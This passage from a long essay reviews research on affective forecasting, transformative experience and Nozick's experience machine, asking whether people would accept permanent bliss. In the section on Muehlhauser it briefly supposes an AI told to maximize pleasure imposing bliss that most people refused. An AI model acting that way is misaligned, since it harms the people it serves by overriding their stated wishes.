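Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, sorted the rest by a faulty scheme, miscoded some results and included conditions designed to reduce the bias. Removing those conditions raised the figure for feelings about the event after a delay from 0.37 to 0.53 and made it significant. Recoding the studies that measured feelings about the event immediately raised the figure from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

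In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues answered that their main result held under either coding. People still overestimated most when researchers asked about their feelings in general after a delay. But if Wilson and Gilbert's figures are right, people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself. The pooled studies can't settle whether they do, because only seven of them measured those feelings after a delay. Five of the seven found overestimates between 0.58 and 0.80, and the other two found underestimates. One of the five was Meyvis and colleagues' survey of McCain supporters, who felt less bad about Obama's victory than they had expected. The McCain supporters in Levine and colleagues' own study had correctly predicted how bad they would feel about it.

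The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. In the study of the baby who suffocated in a playpen, readers answered questions about how well written the story was before they reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay, since the readers were clearly still thinking about the story. Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar article about a child's death. Forecasters read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article, and their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, those who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

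The difference between 4.92 and 4.33 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the forecasters were roughly right about the first reaction. That reaction faded quickly, and a reader's feelings for the rest of the afternoon would probably be closer to 2.93.

Wilson and Gilbert suggested that focalism could explain the misreadings. Someone who expects an election to affect her strongly will think about it more, and so may assume the question is about the election. Levine and colleagues replied that students who rated the election as more important were no more likely to misread the question. The extra questions in the exam study also did not make students expect to think about their grade less, so those questions probably did not work the way the football diary did.

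Levine and colleagues concede that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood even when they understand the question. The disappointed students who got the extra questions still expected to be 0.63 points less happy than they turned out to be. But Levine and colleagues argue that the strength of a feeling can matter for a decision even if the feeling is rare. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, and otherwise be about as happy as before. They still have every reason to keep their other children away from traffic.

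### Intensity, frequency and mood

Few earlier studies had asked separately about the different parts of a feeling. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) did this in two large studies, reported in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, and posted their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants predicted how intensely they would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and how it would affect their mood. They also answered the usual question about their feelings in general.

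The first study followed 643 students at two universities. Two weeks before their first midterm, they predicted their feelings for two days after they learned their grade. The second followed 706 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, they predicted how they would feel in the evening during the week of a Donald Trump victory and three weeks later. Lench and colleagues left out people who thought that either winner would be bad. They compared forecast with reported happiness among people who welcomed Trump's victory, and forecast with reported anger and fear among those who did not.

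The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the average report.

| What people predicted | Exam, 2 days after the grade | Election, same week | Election, 3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| Intensity of feeling about the event | 0.36 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Frequency of feeling about the event | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Mood | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.76 |

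In the election study, people predicted the intensity of their feelings almost exactly, but expected to have those feelings much more often than they did. Participants rated intensity from 1 to 9, and frequency and mood from 1 to 11, where each point stood for 10 percent of the day. The longer scale makes errors look somewhat larger, but not by enough to explain why the error was almost zero for intensity and more than a point for frequency. People also overestimated how much of the day they would spend in the mood they had predicted, by about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and about 18 points three weeks later. We would expect the error to grow like this if people fail to foresee how they will adjust to an event, since they adjust more as time goes on.

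The exam study fits the theory less well. Students also overestimated intensity by a small but significant amount, and their error about mood was barely larger than their error about intensity (p = .049). Only the difference between intensity and frequency was clear.

Lench and colleagues then tried to cause the errors in the laboratory. They reused the fair panel from the job study in *Immune Neglect*, this time telling students that it was choosing people for a paid study. Everyone again received a rejection letter. In one experiment, 118 students spent the next ten minutes either describing their plans for the following day, relaxing, or explaining their thoughts about the rejection. Those who described their plans felt unhappy less often than they had predicted, and those who explained their thoughts about the rejection felt unhappy slightly more often than they had predicted. The activity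 did not significantly affect how accurately students predicted the intensity of their feelings. Focalism may therefore mislead people mainly about how often they will feel something.

In another experiment, with 135 students, the paid study offered $5, $40 or $100. Students who lost the chance of $5 overestimated the intensity of their unhappiness by 1.26 points, those who lost the chance of $40 overestimated it by 0.31, and those who lost the chance of $100 were about right. But even the $100 group rated the importance of being chosen at only 2.33 out of 9, so the result may not apply to events that matter.

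### Ranking people and days

Forecasts also look better when judged by relative rather than absolute accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling found this when they reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies with 1,074 participants, in which the same people predicted and later reported their feelings about the same event.

The improvement is limited. Levine and colleagues give the average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis as .28, so the forecasts account for only about 8 percent of the variation in how people felt. The true relationship may be stronger, however, if many participants misread the question. In the 2008 election study, the correlation was .30 when forecasts and reports were about different things, and much higher when they were about the same thing.

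Moeck and colleagues tested forecasts about ordinary days. For a week, 209 people, mostly from the general public in Australia, used their phones to rate four pleasant feelings (peaceful, relaxed, excited and enthusiastic) and four unpleasant ones (sad, dull, anxious and irritated) from 0 to 100. They rated their feelings at nine random moments a day, and each evening they rated the day as a whole and predicted the next one. They also predicted the whole week at the start and rated it at the end. The table shows the average forecast minus the average report, so a plus sign means people expected more of the feeling than they reported.

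| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with the later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings tomorrow | +3.27 | +2.07 |
| Unpleasant feelings tomorrow | +5.73 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Pleasant feelings next week | +3.29 | −2.15 (not significant) |
| Unpleasant feelings next week | +15.98 | +8.10 |

Moeck and colleagues call these errors small, which is fair for next-day forecasts. But people expected their unpleasant feelings to average 39.70 over the week, and the ratings they made in the moment averaged 23.72, so their forecast was about two thirds too high. The error was smaller when forecasts were compared with people's later summaries instead of those ratings, perhaps because people rely on memory both to predict a week and to sum it up.

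Relative accuracy was much better between people than within one person. People whose forecasts of pleasant feelings averaged 10 points above other people's felt about 8 points better. When one person predicted a day 10 points better than her own average, the day was only about 2.6 points better. People seem to know their usual mood well, but only a little about how tomorrow will differ from it.

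In their second study, 69 Stanford students and alumni named, each morning for two weeks, the thing they were least looking forward to that day. They predicted on a scale from 1 to 5 how it would make them feel, and reported their actual feelings that evening. They overestimated their unpleasant feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their pleasant ones by 0.15, each about 4 percent of the scale. On days when they expected a worse experience than usual, they tended to have one. The events upset people very little, with unpleasant feelings averaging 1.71 out of 5, which left little room for a large error. The study also left out pleasant events.

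### When people expect to feel too little

Psychologists have found that people sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. People enjoy talking to a stranger more than they expect to. They underestimate the distress of being socially excluded, the sadness of a fictional story and the effect of smelling cookies as they bake. Lench and colleagues suggest that this happens when people make a forecast without thinking of something that will stir their feelings. For example, a person can know that there will be cookies without imagining the smell.

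Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016), in *Impact bias or underestimation*, propose an account of both kinds of error. Forecasters usually know some plain facts about an event, such as how large, likely and far off the outcome is and how long it will last. Buechel and colleagues call these facts outcome specifications, and think forecasters pay more attention to them than people living through the event do. Imagining a prize stirs little emotion, so a forecaster has attention to spare to notice that it is $10 rather than $100. Winning one takes up more attention, which leaves less for the amount.

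Suppose forecasters rate the pleasure of winning $10 at 3 out of 10 and the pleasure of winning $100 at 9, while actual winners report 5 and 7. The forecasters are right that the larger prize feels better, but they exaggerate the difference, underestimating the pleasure of the small prize by 2 points and overestimating that of the large one by 2. If researchers studied only large prizes, they would conclude that people overestimate pleasure.

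Length should work like size, so people should overestimate the effect of long events and underestimate that of short ones. Probability and distance should work in reverse, since an unlikely win feels better than a nearly certain one, and money today feels better than money next year. Forecasters should exaggerate these differences too, and so expect too much pleasure from a surprising or immediate prize and too little from an expected or distant one. *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts*, an earlier paper by Buechel, Zhang and colleagues, makes this argument about probability. Someone who has just won a gamble attends mostly to having won and less to the odds.

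The account predicts the largest errors when two specifications push a forecast in the same direction. Eva Buechel, Jiao Zhang and Carey Morewedge tested this in the 2017 version of *Impact bias or underestimation*. In the first experiment, forecasters underestimated how good it would feel to win a smaller prize they expected to win, and overestimated how good it would feel to win a larger one they did not expect. In the second, forecasters underestimated the effect of a short unpleasant video about a distant event and overestimated the effect of a long one about a near event. Two further experiments supported the explanation that experiences are richer in feeling than forecasts, which makes people less sensitive to the specifications during an experience than when forecasting it.

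The account would explain why early studies found so much overestimation, because researchers tended to choose large events such as breakups, tenure decisions and elections. Permanent bliss is larger and longer-lasting than any of these, though the experiments tested only passing events.

The laboratory results on job rejection are hard to fit into this account. If forecasters exaggerate differences in size, students should have overestimated the pain of losing $100 and underestimated the pain of losing $5. Lench and colleagues found something closer to the opposite: the overestimate was largest for $5 and disappeared for $100. Moeck and colleagues present their findings on unpleasant daily events as support for the account, because the events were near and probable. But Buechel and colleagues expect people to overestimate the effect of events that are near or improbable, so only the nearness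 of the daily events supports the account.

### Mixed findings on positive feelings

*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) lists 24 comparisons of the predicted and actual intensity of feelings, from studies published since 2019. Of the 21 comparisons of unpleasant feelings, 16 found overestimates and two found underestimates. Danish soldiers, for example, overestimated their fear on deployment to Afghanistan, and people who caught COVID-19 felt less regret and guilt than they had expected.

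Of the seventeen results on pleasant feelings, six were overestimates, six were underestimates, two showed no significant error, and three showed errors with no particular direction. The same soldiers overestimated their excitement, while people in another study underestimated how happy reading their own and other people's memories would make them.

Some of these underestimates are examples of the impact bias. In one election study, people whose candidate lost had more pleasant feelings afterwards than they had predicted, so they were too gloomy about a bad event, while people whose candidate won overestimated their pleasant feelings. This explains part of the split, but not why people underestimated their enjoyment of pleasant things, such as reading old memories. Patel and Urry reviewed only a selection of recent work, so their counts can't show how common each error is. The counts do show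 that if a researcher knows only that someone has predicted a pleasant feeling, there is little basis for guessing which way the prediction is wrong.

The direction may also depend on who is predicting. Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, gave 34 students and 34 people over 65 in China written descriptions of ten pictures and asked them to predict how pleasant each would be. The participants rated the real pictures a week later. The students overestimated how pleasant the pleasant pictures would be, and the older people underestimated it by a similar amount. Neither group made a significant error about the unpleasant ones. The average error for pleasant pictures across all 68 people was close to zero, so people's predictions would have looked accurate from the average alone. The samples were small, though, and looking at a picture is a mild pleasure.

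The kind of pleasure may matter too. In the Australian study, people overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be the next day, but accurately predicted or underestimated how relaxed and peaceful they would be. Patel and Urry note that researchers have recently studied strong, aroused emotions such as excitement much more than calm ones such as contentment. In the election study, the winning side overestimated both kinds. If the Australian pattern holds elsewhere, people who imagine bliss as endless excitement may expect too much of it, while those who imagine it as peace may be about right or expect too little.

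## The view that some experiences cannot be imagined in advance

Both sides in that dispute assume people can form a forecast and disagree about how far off it is. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some experiences people have nothing to base a forecast on. Philosophers have debated her argument since. If it applies to permanent bliss, someone who expects bliss to feel glorious and someone who expects it to feel empty are both guessing.

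### Paul's argument

Paul begins with the textbook account of rational choice. A person gives each possible outcome of an option a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. She can't do this if she has no value for one of the outcomes. Villiger (2024) reconstructs the argument from there in *Transformative Experience*, an overview with the same title as Paul's book.

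1. To choose rationally, a person needs some idea of how good each outcome would be.
2. In big personal decisions, much of that value lies in what it would be like to live through the outcome. Paul calls this subjective value.
3. A person works out the subjective value of an outcome by imagining herself living it.
4. She cannot do this for a kind of experience that she has never had.
5. Some of these experiences would also change what she cares about, so she might judge the outcome differently afterwards.
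6. She therefore cannot give such an outcome a subjective value beforehand, and cannot choose rationally on the basis of what it would be like.

Paul's simplest example of step 4 is durian, a tropical fruit. Crockett's encyclopedia article *Transformative Experience* (2026) repeats two descriptions from Paul's book, that durian smells like dead rats and that people either love it or despise it. Someone who has never eaten durian can know both facts without knowing how it would taste to her or which group she would join. She would find out by taking one bite, and Paul calls this kind of discovery an epistemic transformation.

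Having a first child adds step 5. A woman who cares most about her career may find, after becoming a mother, that she cares most about her child and judges her old life by new standards. Paul calls this a personal transformation, and she calls an experience that transforms someone in both ways a transformative experience. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people cannot rationally make the decision to have a child, at least if they base it on what they think being a parent would be like.

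A prospective parent could instead decide on things she can predict, such as money and sleep. Paul thinks this is not enough, because the unknown part might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Nor does she accept asking other parents as a full substitute for imagining it, since she thinks that an authentic choice requires a person to grasp her own future from the inside. (How far reports from others can help is a question about whether to trust judgments made before or after an experience.)

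This problem differs from the impact bias. If people reliably overestimate how happy prizes will make them, a forecaster can correct for the error by expecting a bit less. But suppose a woman who has never tasted durian predicts that she will enjoy it 6 out of 10. Her guess isn't based on how durian tastes to her, and the truth could be 1 or 10, so she doesn't know whether to raise or lower it. The average guess of many such people might still match their average enjoyment, so the failure would show only in relative accuracy, which is how well the guesses predict who will enjoy it more.

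Permanent bliss seems to fit Paul's definition. Nobody has felt unbroken pleasure for years, and someone who did might stop caring about her work or her friends. Unlike the taste of durian, though, permanent bliss is pleasant by stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a similar thought experiment by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, in which everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look, even without knowing what the experience is like.

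Paul replies that people who look into the box for this reason are borrowing other people's valuation of the experience instead of choosing on the basis of what it is like. This seems right, but it concedes a lot, since a person can know that permanent bliss would be very pleasant without being able to imagine it. She still lacks a sense of how much a lifetime of that pleasure would be worth to her compared with what she would give up.

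Villiger's *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021) offers another way to choose without a forecast. People tend to feel bad things more strongly than good ones, so the worst possible feelings about parenthood are further below neutral than the best are above it. If a person treats every value in that range as equally likely, the expected value of having a child is negative, and someone who is content without children can rationally stay childless. That assumption is weak, because people know that some feelings about parenthood are more common than others. Permanent bliss is stipulated to include no bad feelings, so the same reasoning would favour accepting it, as far as feelings go.

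### Can people work it out from what they know?

Other philosophers think we can know more about unfamiliar experiences in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence about what being a parent is like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually scale up to imagining parenthood. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that similarities to familiar experiences give people partial knowledge of a new one, which is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be.

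Paul answers Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already know what parenthood is like, so having a child would not be transformative for her. This protects the argument but makes it harder to apply. Whether an experience is transformative now depends on how well a particular person can imagine it, so calling it transformative doesn't show that she can't imagine it.

In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, including Paul, looked for a measurable sign of the difference. They contrast a colour-blind person who sees red for the first time with someone who first tries an avocado and raspberry milkshake. Anyone who knows avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can roughly imagine the drink, but the colour-blind person has no similar experience from which to imagine red. The researchers reasoned that earlier learning should not help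 someone adapt to an experience of a truly new kind.

The researchers tested this with a simulation inspired by *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about a two-dimensional world. A computer program controlled an agent in a flat 10-by-10 grid containing one of four rectangular shapes. From inside the grid, any shape looks like a line, so the agent had to move around it to identify it. Once the program had learned a good strategy, the researchers either enlarged the flat grid to 12 by 12 or added a third dimension, which let the agent jump up and look down.

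The researchers then measured how long the program took to learn a new strategy when it started from its old one and from a scrambled version of it, which contained the same amount of information but was useless. They ran each version 1,000 times. In the larger flat grid, the program took 8.35 seconds on average with its old strategy and 73.05 seconds with the scrambled one. In three dimensions, it took 6.70 seconds with the old strategy and 6.78 with the scrambled one, so what it had learned in the flat world gave no detectable advantage.

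Adapting to the third dimension was also quick, and from above the agent could identify the shape at a glance. An experience can therefore be transformative in this sense without being difficult or unpleasant to adjust to. Ongchoco and colleagues also treat the difference as a matter of degree, because old knowledge may be partly useful.

Fifty people who imagined being a circle in Flatland thought a third dimension would be a bigger change than a larger flat world. They thought it would be harder to imagine, harder to describe to friends and more likely to change how they acted. The difference was clearest for describing it and weakest for imagining it (p = .034).

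The simulation models only step 4 of Paul's argument. The agent's goal and rewards stayed the same, whereas a person in permanent bliss might come to want different things. The simulation also measures learning what to do, and the program had no feelings to predict. But it does raise the question of whether decades of unbroken pleasure would be a new kind of experience. If bliss is ordinary pleasure that continues, people can build an idea of it from good moments they remember, as they can with the milkshake. If it is a new kind of experience, those memories may be as little use as the flat strategy was in three dimensions.

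### How people value what they have not tried

People often judge the value of unfamiliar things, and experiments have shown two ways they do it. One is to combine memories, as with the milkshake. In a brain-imaging experiment that Ongchoco and colleagues cite, researchers created 13 foods by combining familiar ones, such as a jelly made with tea, and scanned 19 people who had never tasted the combinations. Brain cells tend to respond less to something they have just responded to, so researchers can test whether two thoughts use the same cells.

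When people thought of tea jelly straight after tea, two brain regions involved in memory and valuation responded less than when they thought of it after an unrelated food. This suggests they were building the idea of tea jelly from their memory of tea. The effect was weaker in a second group of 20 people, who had tasted one sample of each combination beforehand. It also shrank in the first group as they kept imagining the foods, so imagining something repeatedly may partly replace trying it.

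Imagining a new experience from remembered parts always produces an answer, even when they are the wrong parts. Someone who imagines permanent bliss will probably start from moments such as falling in love or finishing something hard. Those moments ended and were about something, so the result describes a different state, though she may feel confident in it. Crockett notes that some data suggest a similar shortcut in transformative decisions, where people may judge the new life by what they value now.

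People also tend to weigh a feature by how easy it is to evaluate, even if other features matter more, which psychologists call the evaluability bias. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, illustrate this with a shopper who knows nothing about diamonds. He cares about clarity but can't assess it, so he chooses by size and may overpay for a large, cloudy stone.

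Chituc and colleagues were responding to Reuter and Messerli (2018), who had asked people how they would decide whether to have a child. People did not give more weight to what having a child would feel like than to the other considerations, and Reuter and Messerli concluded that subjective value is often much less important than Paul assumes. Chituc and colleagues suspected that people gave it modest weight because they couldn't judge what the experience would feel like.

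They put the same question to 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated what parenthood would feel like at 8.01, below discussing it with their partner (9.27), the cost (8.95) and whether it fitted their life goals (8.70). The researchers then offered an imaginary trip to the future, where each person would spend 24 hours as the parent of their own child and return with perfect memories. Seventy-six percent said they would go. Of these, 91 percent would pay, and the median price was $150, with a highest offer of $10 million. People who leaned towards having children but were unsure were the most willing to go, at 96 percent, compared with 47 percent of those who were certain they didn't want any.

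So most people want to know what parenthood would feel like, even if they rate other things higher when they have to decide without knowing. However, the money was imaginary, and a day in the future would also show a person how she and her partner were coping and what had happened to her career. Some participants said they wanted that kind of information, so their interest in the trip doesn't measure only how much they wanted to know the feeling. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (Zoh, Paul and Crockett, 2024) develops the argument with new results that also support the view that people care about subjective value.

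The evaluability bias could also affect answers about permanent bliss. People can easily see that bliss would mean losing their friends and giving up their work, but they would struggle to judge what a lifetime of intense pleasure would be worth. Someone who refuses bliss and cites her friends may therefore still care a good deal about how it would feel. That people seldom mention the feeling doesn't show that it matters little to them.

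Reuter and Messerli also argued that people can decide rationally as long as what an experience is like counts for less than everything else combined. In their model, each consideration gets a weight, and an option scores between 0 and 1 on each. If the feeling has a weight of 0.2, it can add at most 0.2 to the total, however good it is. Villiger objects in *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023) that the model works only because of this cap. Without it, the unknown feeling could be good or bad enough to outweigh the rest, as Paul says. A cap is especially hard to justify for permanent bliss, which by definition offers far more pleasure than any ordinary option.

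### A test using forecasting studies

In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) tested Paul's claim against the psychological evidence. They reasoned that if people cannot imagine transformative experiences, they should forecast them less accurately than ordinary ones.

Researchers took the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had pooled and sorted them by kind of event. They counted an event, such as a serious disease, as transformative if people could not know what it was like without going through it and it would also change their preferences. Ordinary events, such as a football game, met neither condition. The researchers dropped about 30 percent of the studies because these measured particular emotions rather than happiness, and others because the results combined more than one kind of event. This left four studies of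 transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of ordinary events, with 4,104.

The meta-analysis measured the error in each study with Hedges's g, the gap between the average forecast and the average report in standard deviations. It then averaged the sizes of these gaps, regardless of whether they were overestimates or underestimates, giving larger studies more weight. The average error was 0.71 for transformative events and 0.70 for ordinary ones, a difference that was not significant (p = .49).

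A nonsignificant difference does not prove that two numbers are the same, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 0.24, the smallest difference they found that psychologists treat as clinically relevant. That figure is relative to how much the errors varied, and equals about 0.10 on the errors' own scale. The actual difference was about 0.01, well within the limit (p < .001). They concluded that transformative experiences are not harder to imagine because they are transformative, provided that forecasts of happiness are a fair measure of imagining.

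The evidence for equality is weaker than these figures suggest. Four studies are very few, and the test treated the 5,030 participants, rather than the 48 studies, as independent observations. The published figures imply that the errors varied between studies by roughly 0.4, so an average of four studies could easily be off by 0.2, about twice the test's margin of 0.10.

Mathony and Messerli dropped the plus and minus signs so that overestimates in some studies would not cancel underestimates in others, but this also removed information about the direction of the errors. If people erred in one direction about ordinary events and in both directions about transformative ones, the two averages could still be the same. The method also counts chance differences as errors, so even a set of perfect forecasts would score above zero.

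Restoring the signs would not solve the main problem, which is that g compares group averages. The average guess about durian could be right, and g zero, even if no individual had any idea what it would be like. To test Paul's claim, researchers would have to check whether individuals' forecasts of transformative experiences correlate with how happy those individuals turn out to be.

Mathony and Messerli kept the studies about happiness, usually happiness in general, where the dispute over whether people misread the questions is sharpest. If those questions produce much of the error in both groups, we can learn little about imagination from similar averages. Mathony and Messerli reply that they need only compare the two groups, so it doesn't matter whether the impact bias is real. That works if the questions distort both kinds of forecast equally, but this is hard to check when one group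 has only four studies.

Mathony and Messerli also defend happiness as a measure of subjective value. Paul, in discussing parenthood, treats lower happiness as a sign of lower subjective value. But she denies that pleasure is all that matters in an experience. A person can also predict a happiness rating without imagining the event. Someone asked how happy she would be after a grave diagnosis, for example, may reason that most people cope. Mathony and Messerli find it more plausible that participants imagined the event from their own point of view, but they grant that they lack the data to be sure.

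The result counts against using Paul's argument to claim that people forecast life-changing events less accurately than ordinary ones. But an average error of 0.7 is large for ordinary events too, so people may be equally bad at forecasting both. The result bears only weakly on permanent bliss, because even a serious illness differs far less from ordinary life than decades of intense pleasure would.

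A more direct test would follow the same people through a transformative event. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something they could not have learned otherwise. Parents might feel this and still have predicted their happiness quite well.

### Kauppinen's reply

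In *What's So Great About Experience?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen grants, for the sake of argument, that people cannot know what some experiences will be like, but argues that they can usually choose rationally anyway.

Kauppinen first claims that the only thing good about an experience, considered as an experience, is its hedonic quality, meaning how pleasant it is and how much it contributes to happiness. Paul thinks experiences can also be valuable for being rich, new or varied. Kauppinen asks us to imagine someone who watches *Macbeth* attentively, learns nothing from it and doesn't enjoy it at all. Her experience may have been rich, but he can't see what good it did her. He thinks novelty is valuable mostly because it keeps us from getting bored.

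If he is right, a person needs to know much less than Paul supposes. She needs to know only roughly how pleasant durian will be, not how it tastes. She can make at least a very rough forecast, because she can be confident that eating it will be less horrible than having a tooth pulled and less enjoyable than winning a Nobel Prize.

Kauppinen next uses the impact bias to argue that the remaining uncertainty matters less than it seems. He notes that people's feelings usually return close to normal after major events, so he thinks a person will probably be about as happy in the long run with a child as without one. There are exceptions, such as caring for a severely disabled child without family or community support, but people can predict that these will be hard. Weaknesses in the evidence for the impact bias also weaken his argument, though it requires only that most people adapt.

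Kauppinen also thinks that other things, such as achievement, relationships and a meaningful life, usually matter more than experience in big decisions. When Paul Gauguin left his family and moved to Tahiti, he presumably didn't know what living there would be like. He could still know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one, and could estimate which choice made that more likely. Kauppinen thinks people should ask what a choice means for the story of their lives, such as whether it builds on their past efforts and commitments.

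Paul instead proposes choosing based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. She calls the value of this discovery revelatory value. Curiosity is a good enough reason to taste durian, but Kauppinen thinks it is a poor reason to have a child. In his example, the discovery is worth 10 points, while the experience of being a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100. The discovery is worth too little to settle the question, and a person who stays childless also discovers what a childless life is like. His objection applies even more strongly to permanent bliss, since someone who entered it out of curiosity could not leave if it disappointed her.

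Kauppinen accepts that Paul's sceptical argument cannot be answered in rare cases where a choice has a dramatic, lasting and unpredictable effect on experience. Permanent bliss would be dramatic and lasting. Whether it is unpredictable depends on his first claim, that hedonic quality is all that matters in an experience. If he is right, the value of bliss is not in doubt, because the offer is of intense pleasure. If Paul is right that other features matter too, a person could know exactly how pleasant bliss would be without knowing how good it would be to live in it.

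His reassurance that people adapt does not apply in either case, because permanent bliss does not fade. This weakens his view that achievement and relationships should decide the matter, since he holds it partly because most choices make little lasting difference to happiness. To reject permanent bliss on these grounds, he would have to show that achievement and relationships outweigh a lifetime of intense pleasure. He offers some evidence that people often put friendship or achievement ahead of their own happiness in ordinary choices, but they give up much less happiness in those cases.

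## The view that refusing permanent bliss is not a forecast

These forecasting errors would not matter to someone who agrees that permanent bliss would feel wonderful but refuses it because she wants other things from life. Many philosophers think people refuse a life of guaranteed pleasure for reasons like this, and their main evidence is Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

### Nozick's argument

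Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks her experiences in advance, and once inside she believes they are really happening. Nozick then removes the practical objections. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out and look after them. She may feel some distress just before she plugs in, but it lasts a few moments and a lifetime of bliss follows. In the 1974 version she comes out every two years to choose her next experiences, while in a 1989 version she enters for life and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines.

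Nozick expects people to refuse and suggests three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks that someone who has spent years in the tank is no longer brave or cowardly, kind or unkind, witty or dull. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

Nozick stipulates that life in the machine would feel as good as possible, so if a woman still refuses to enter, something other than the feelings must explain her refusal. She can agree that life there would be wonderful, in which case she has made no forecast that anyone could correct.

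In one of Nozick's examples, which involves no machine, a man takes pride in his art and his family and never learns that the critics laugh at him, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Most parents would not wish this life on a child. They can't be mispredicting how it feels, because Nozick specifies that the man enjoys it.

Only some of the objections to the experience machine apply to permanent bliss. Someone who simply feels intense pleasure need not believe anything false, so the objection to being deceived does not apply. The worry about doing nothing and being nobody in particular is stronger, since a person in the machine at least thinks she is writing novels. Nozick also doubts that people want to feel happy all the time. They want to be moved by tragedy and to understand things, and those experiences feel quite different from happiness.

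He thinks people also care about the shape of a life. Most would rather have a life that gets steadily happier than one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total happiness is the same, and they would give up some happiness for the better shape. But he allows that they might choose the declining life if it contained vastly more happiness. Permanent bliss offers vastly more happiness than an ordinary life, so his argument shows at most that other things matter, not that they matter enough to outweigh that difference.

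### Muehlhauser's pleasure machine

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011), a writer on AI, argues against people who think that everyone acts only for pleasure, or that programmers could make a superintelligent machine safe by telling it to maximize pleasure. He asks them to suppose that scientists could connect their brains to a machine that gives "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure", without a simulated life, for the rest of an abnormally long life. The scientists would then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could ever interfere. He reports that most people say no, and that they also want other things, such as visiting Costa Rica and seeing the people they love succeed.

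If people are right about what they want, an AI that succeeded in maximizing pleasure would still fail them, because it would give everyone the permanent bliss that most had refused and take away everything else.

Muehlhauser did not run a survey, and his wording may have put people off. The trip into space is meant to rule out interference, but it is also frightening. One reader suggested that the word "machine" makes people think of a morphine pump. Muehlhauser grants that people can misjudge their own desires from such cases, so he adds evidence from neuroscience that wanting and liking are separate processes. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no sign of liking it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as ever. When researchers gave rats intensely salty food during their first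 shortage of salt, the rats' brains showed the activity that goes with wanting it, although they had never found such food pleasant.

These experiments count against the idea that every desire is a desire for pleasure, but they do less to show that refusing permanent bliss is wise. If a person can want things without liking them, she can also want things that do her no good, as many addicts do, so her wanting to keep her present life leaves open whether it is the better one. Another reader pointed out that a machine could stimulate the brain's wanting along with its liking, so that the person inside would have everything she wanted. That might satisfy her once she was inside, but it doesn't give a mother who now wants her daughter to do well a reason to enter.

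### Whether the stipulation sinks in

Both arguments assume that people asked to imagine a perfect machine do so. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, a philosopher who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, doubts this. Rawlette (2010) argues in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us* that "our intuitions are not always responsive to stipulation". A woman can read that the pleasure never fades, think she has taken this in, and still feel reluctant because she is picturing boredom, a breakdown, or her own grief for her friends (which immune neglect could lead her to exaggerate). Rawlette thinks philosophers should fill in the concrete details that would make such worries groundless, instead of asking people to ignore them. People's feelings about the machine might then become less negative.

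Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains how this could happen. He draws on a theory that an intuition comes from a fast, unconscious process in which the brain compares a new situation with past experiences and predicts what comes next. When a thought experiment gives few details, the brain compares it with the nearest real experiences, which have many features that the philosopher left out or even ruled out. A person's gut reaction to pleasure that never fades may therefore draw on pleasures that did fade. She would then be making a forecast without noticing it, and if asked why she refused permanent bliss, she might sincerely say it was because of her friends.

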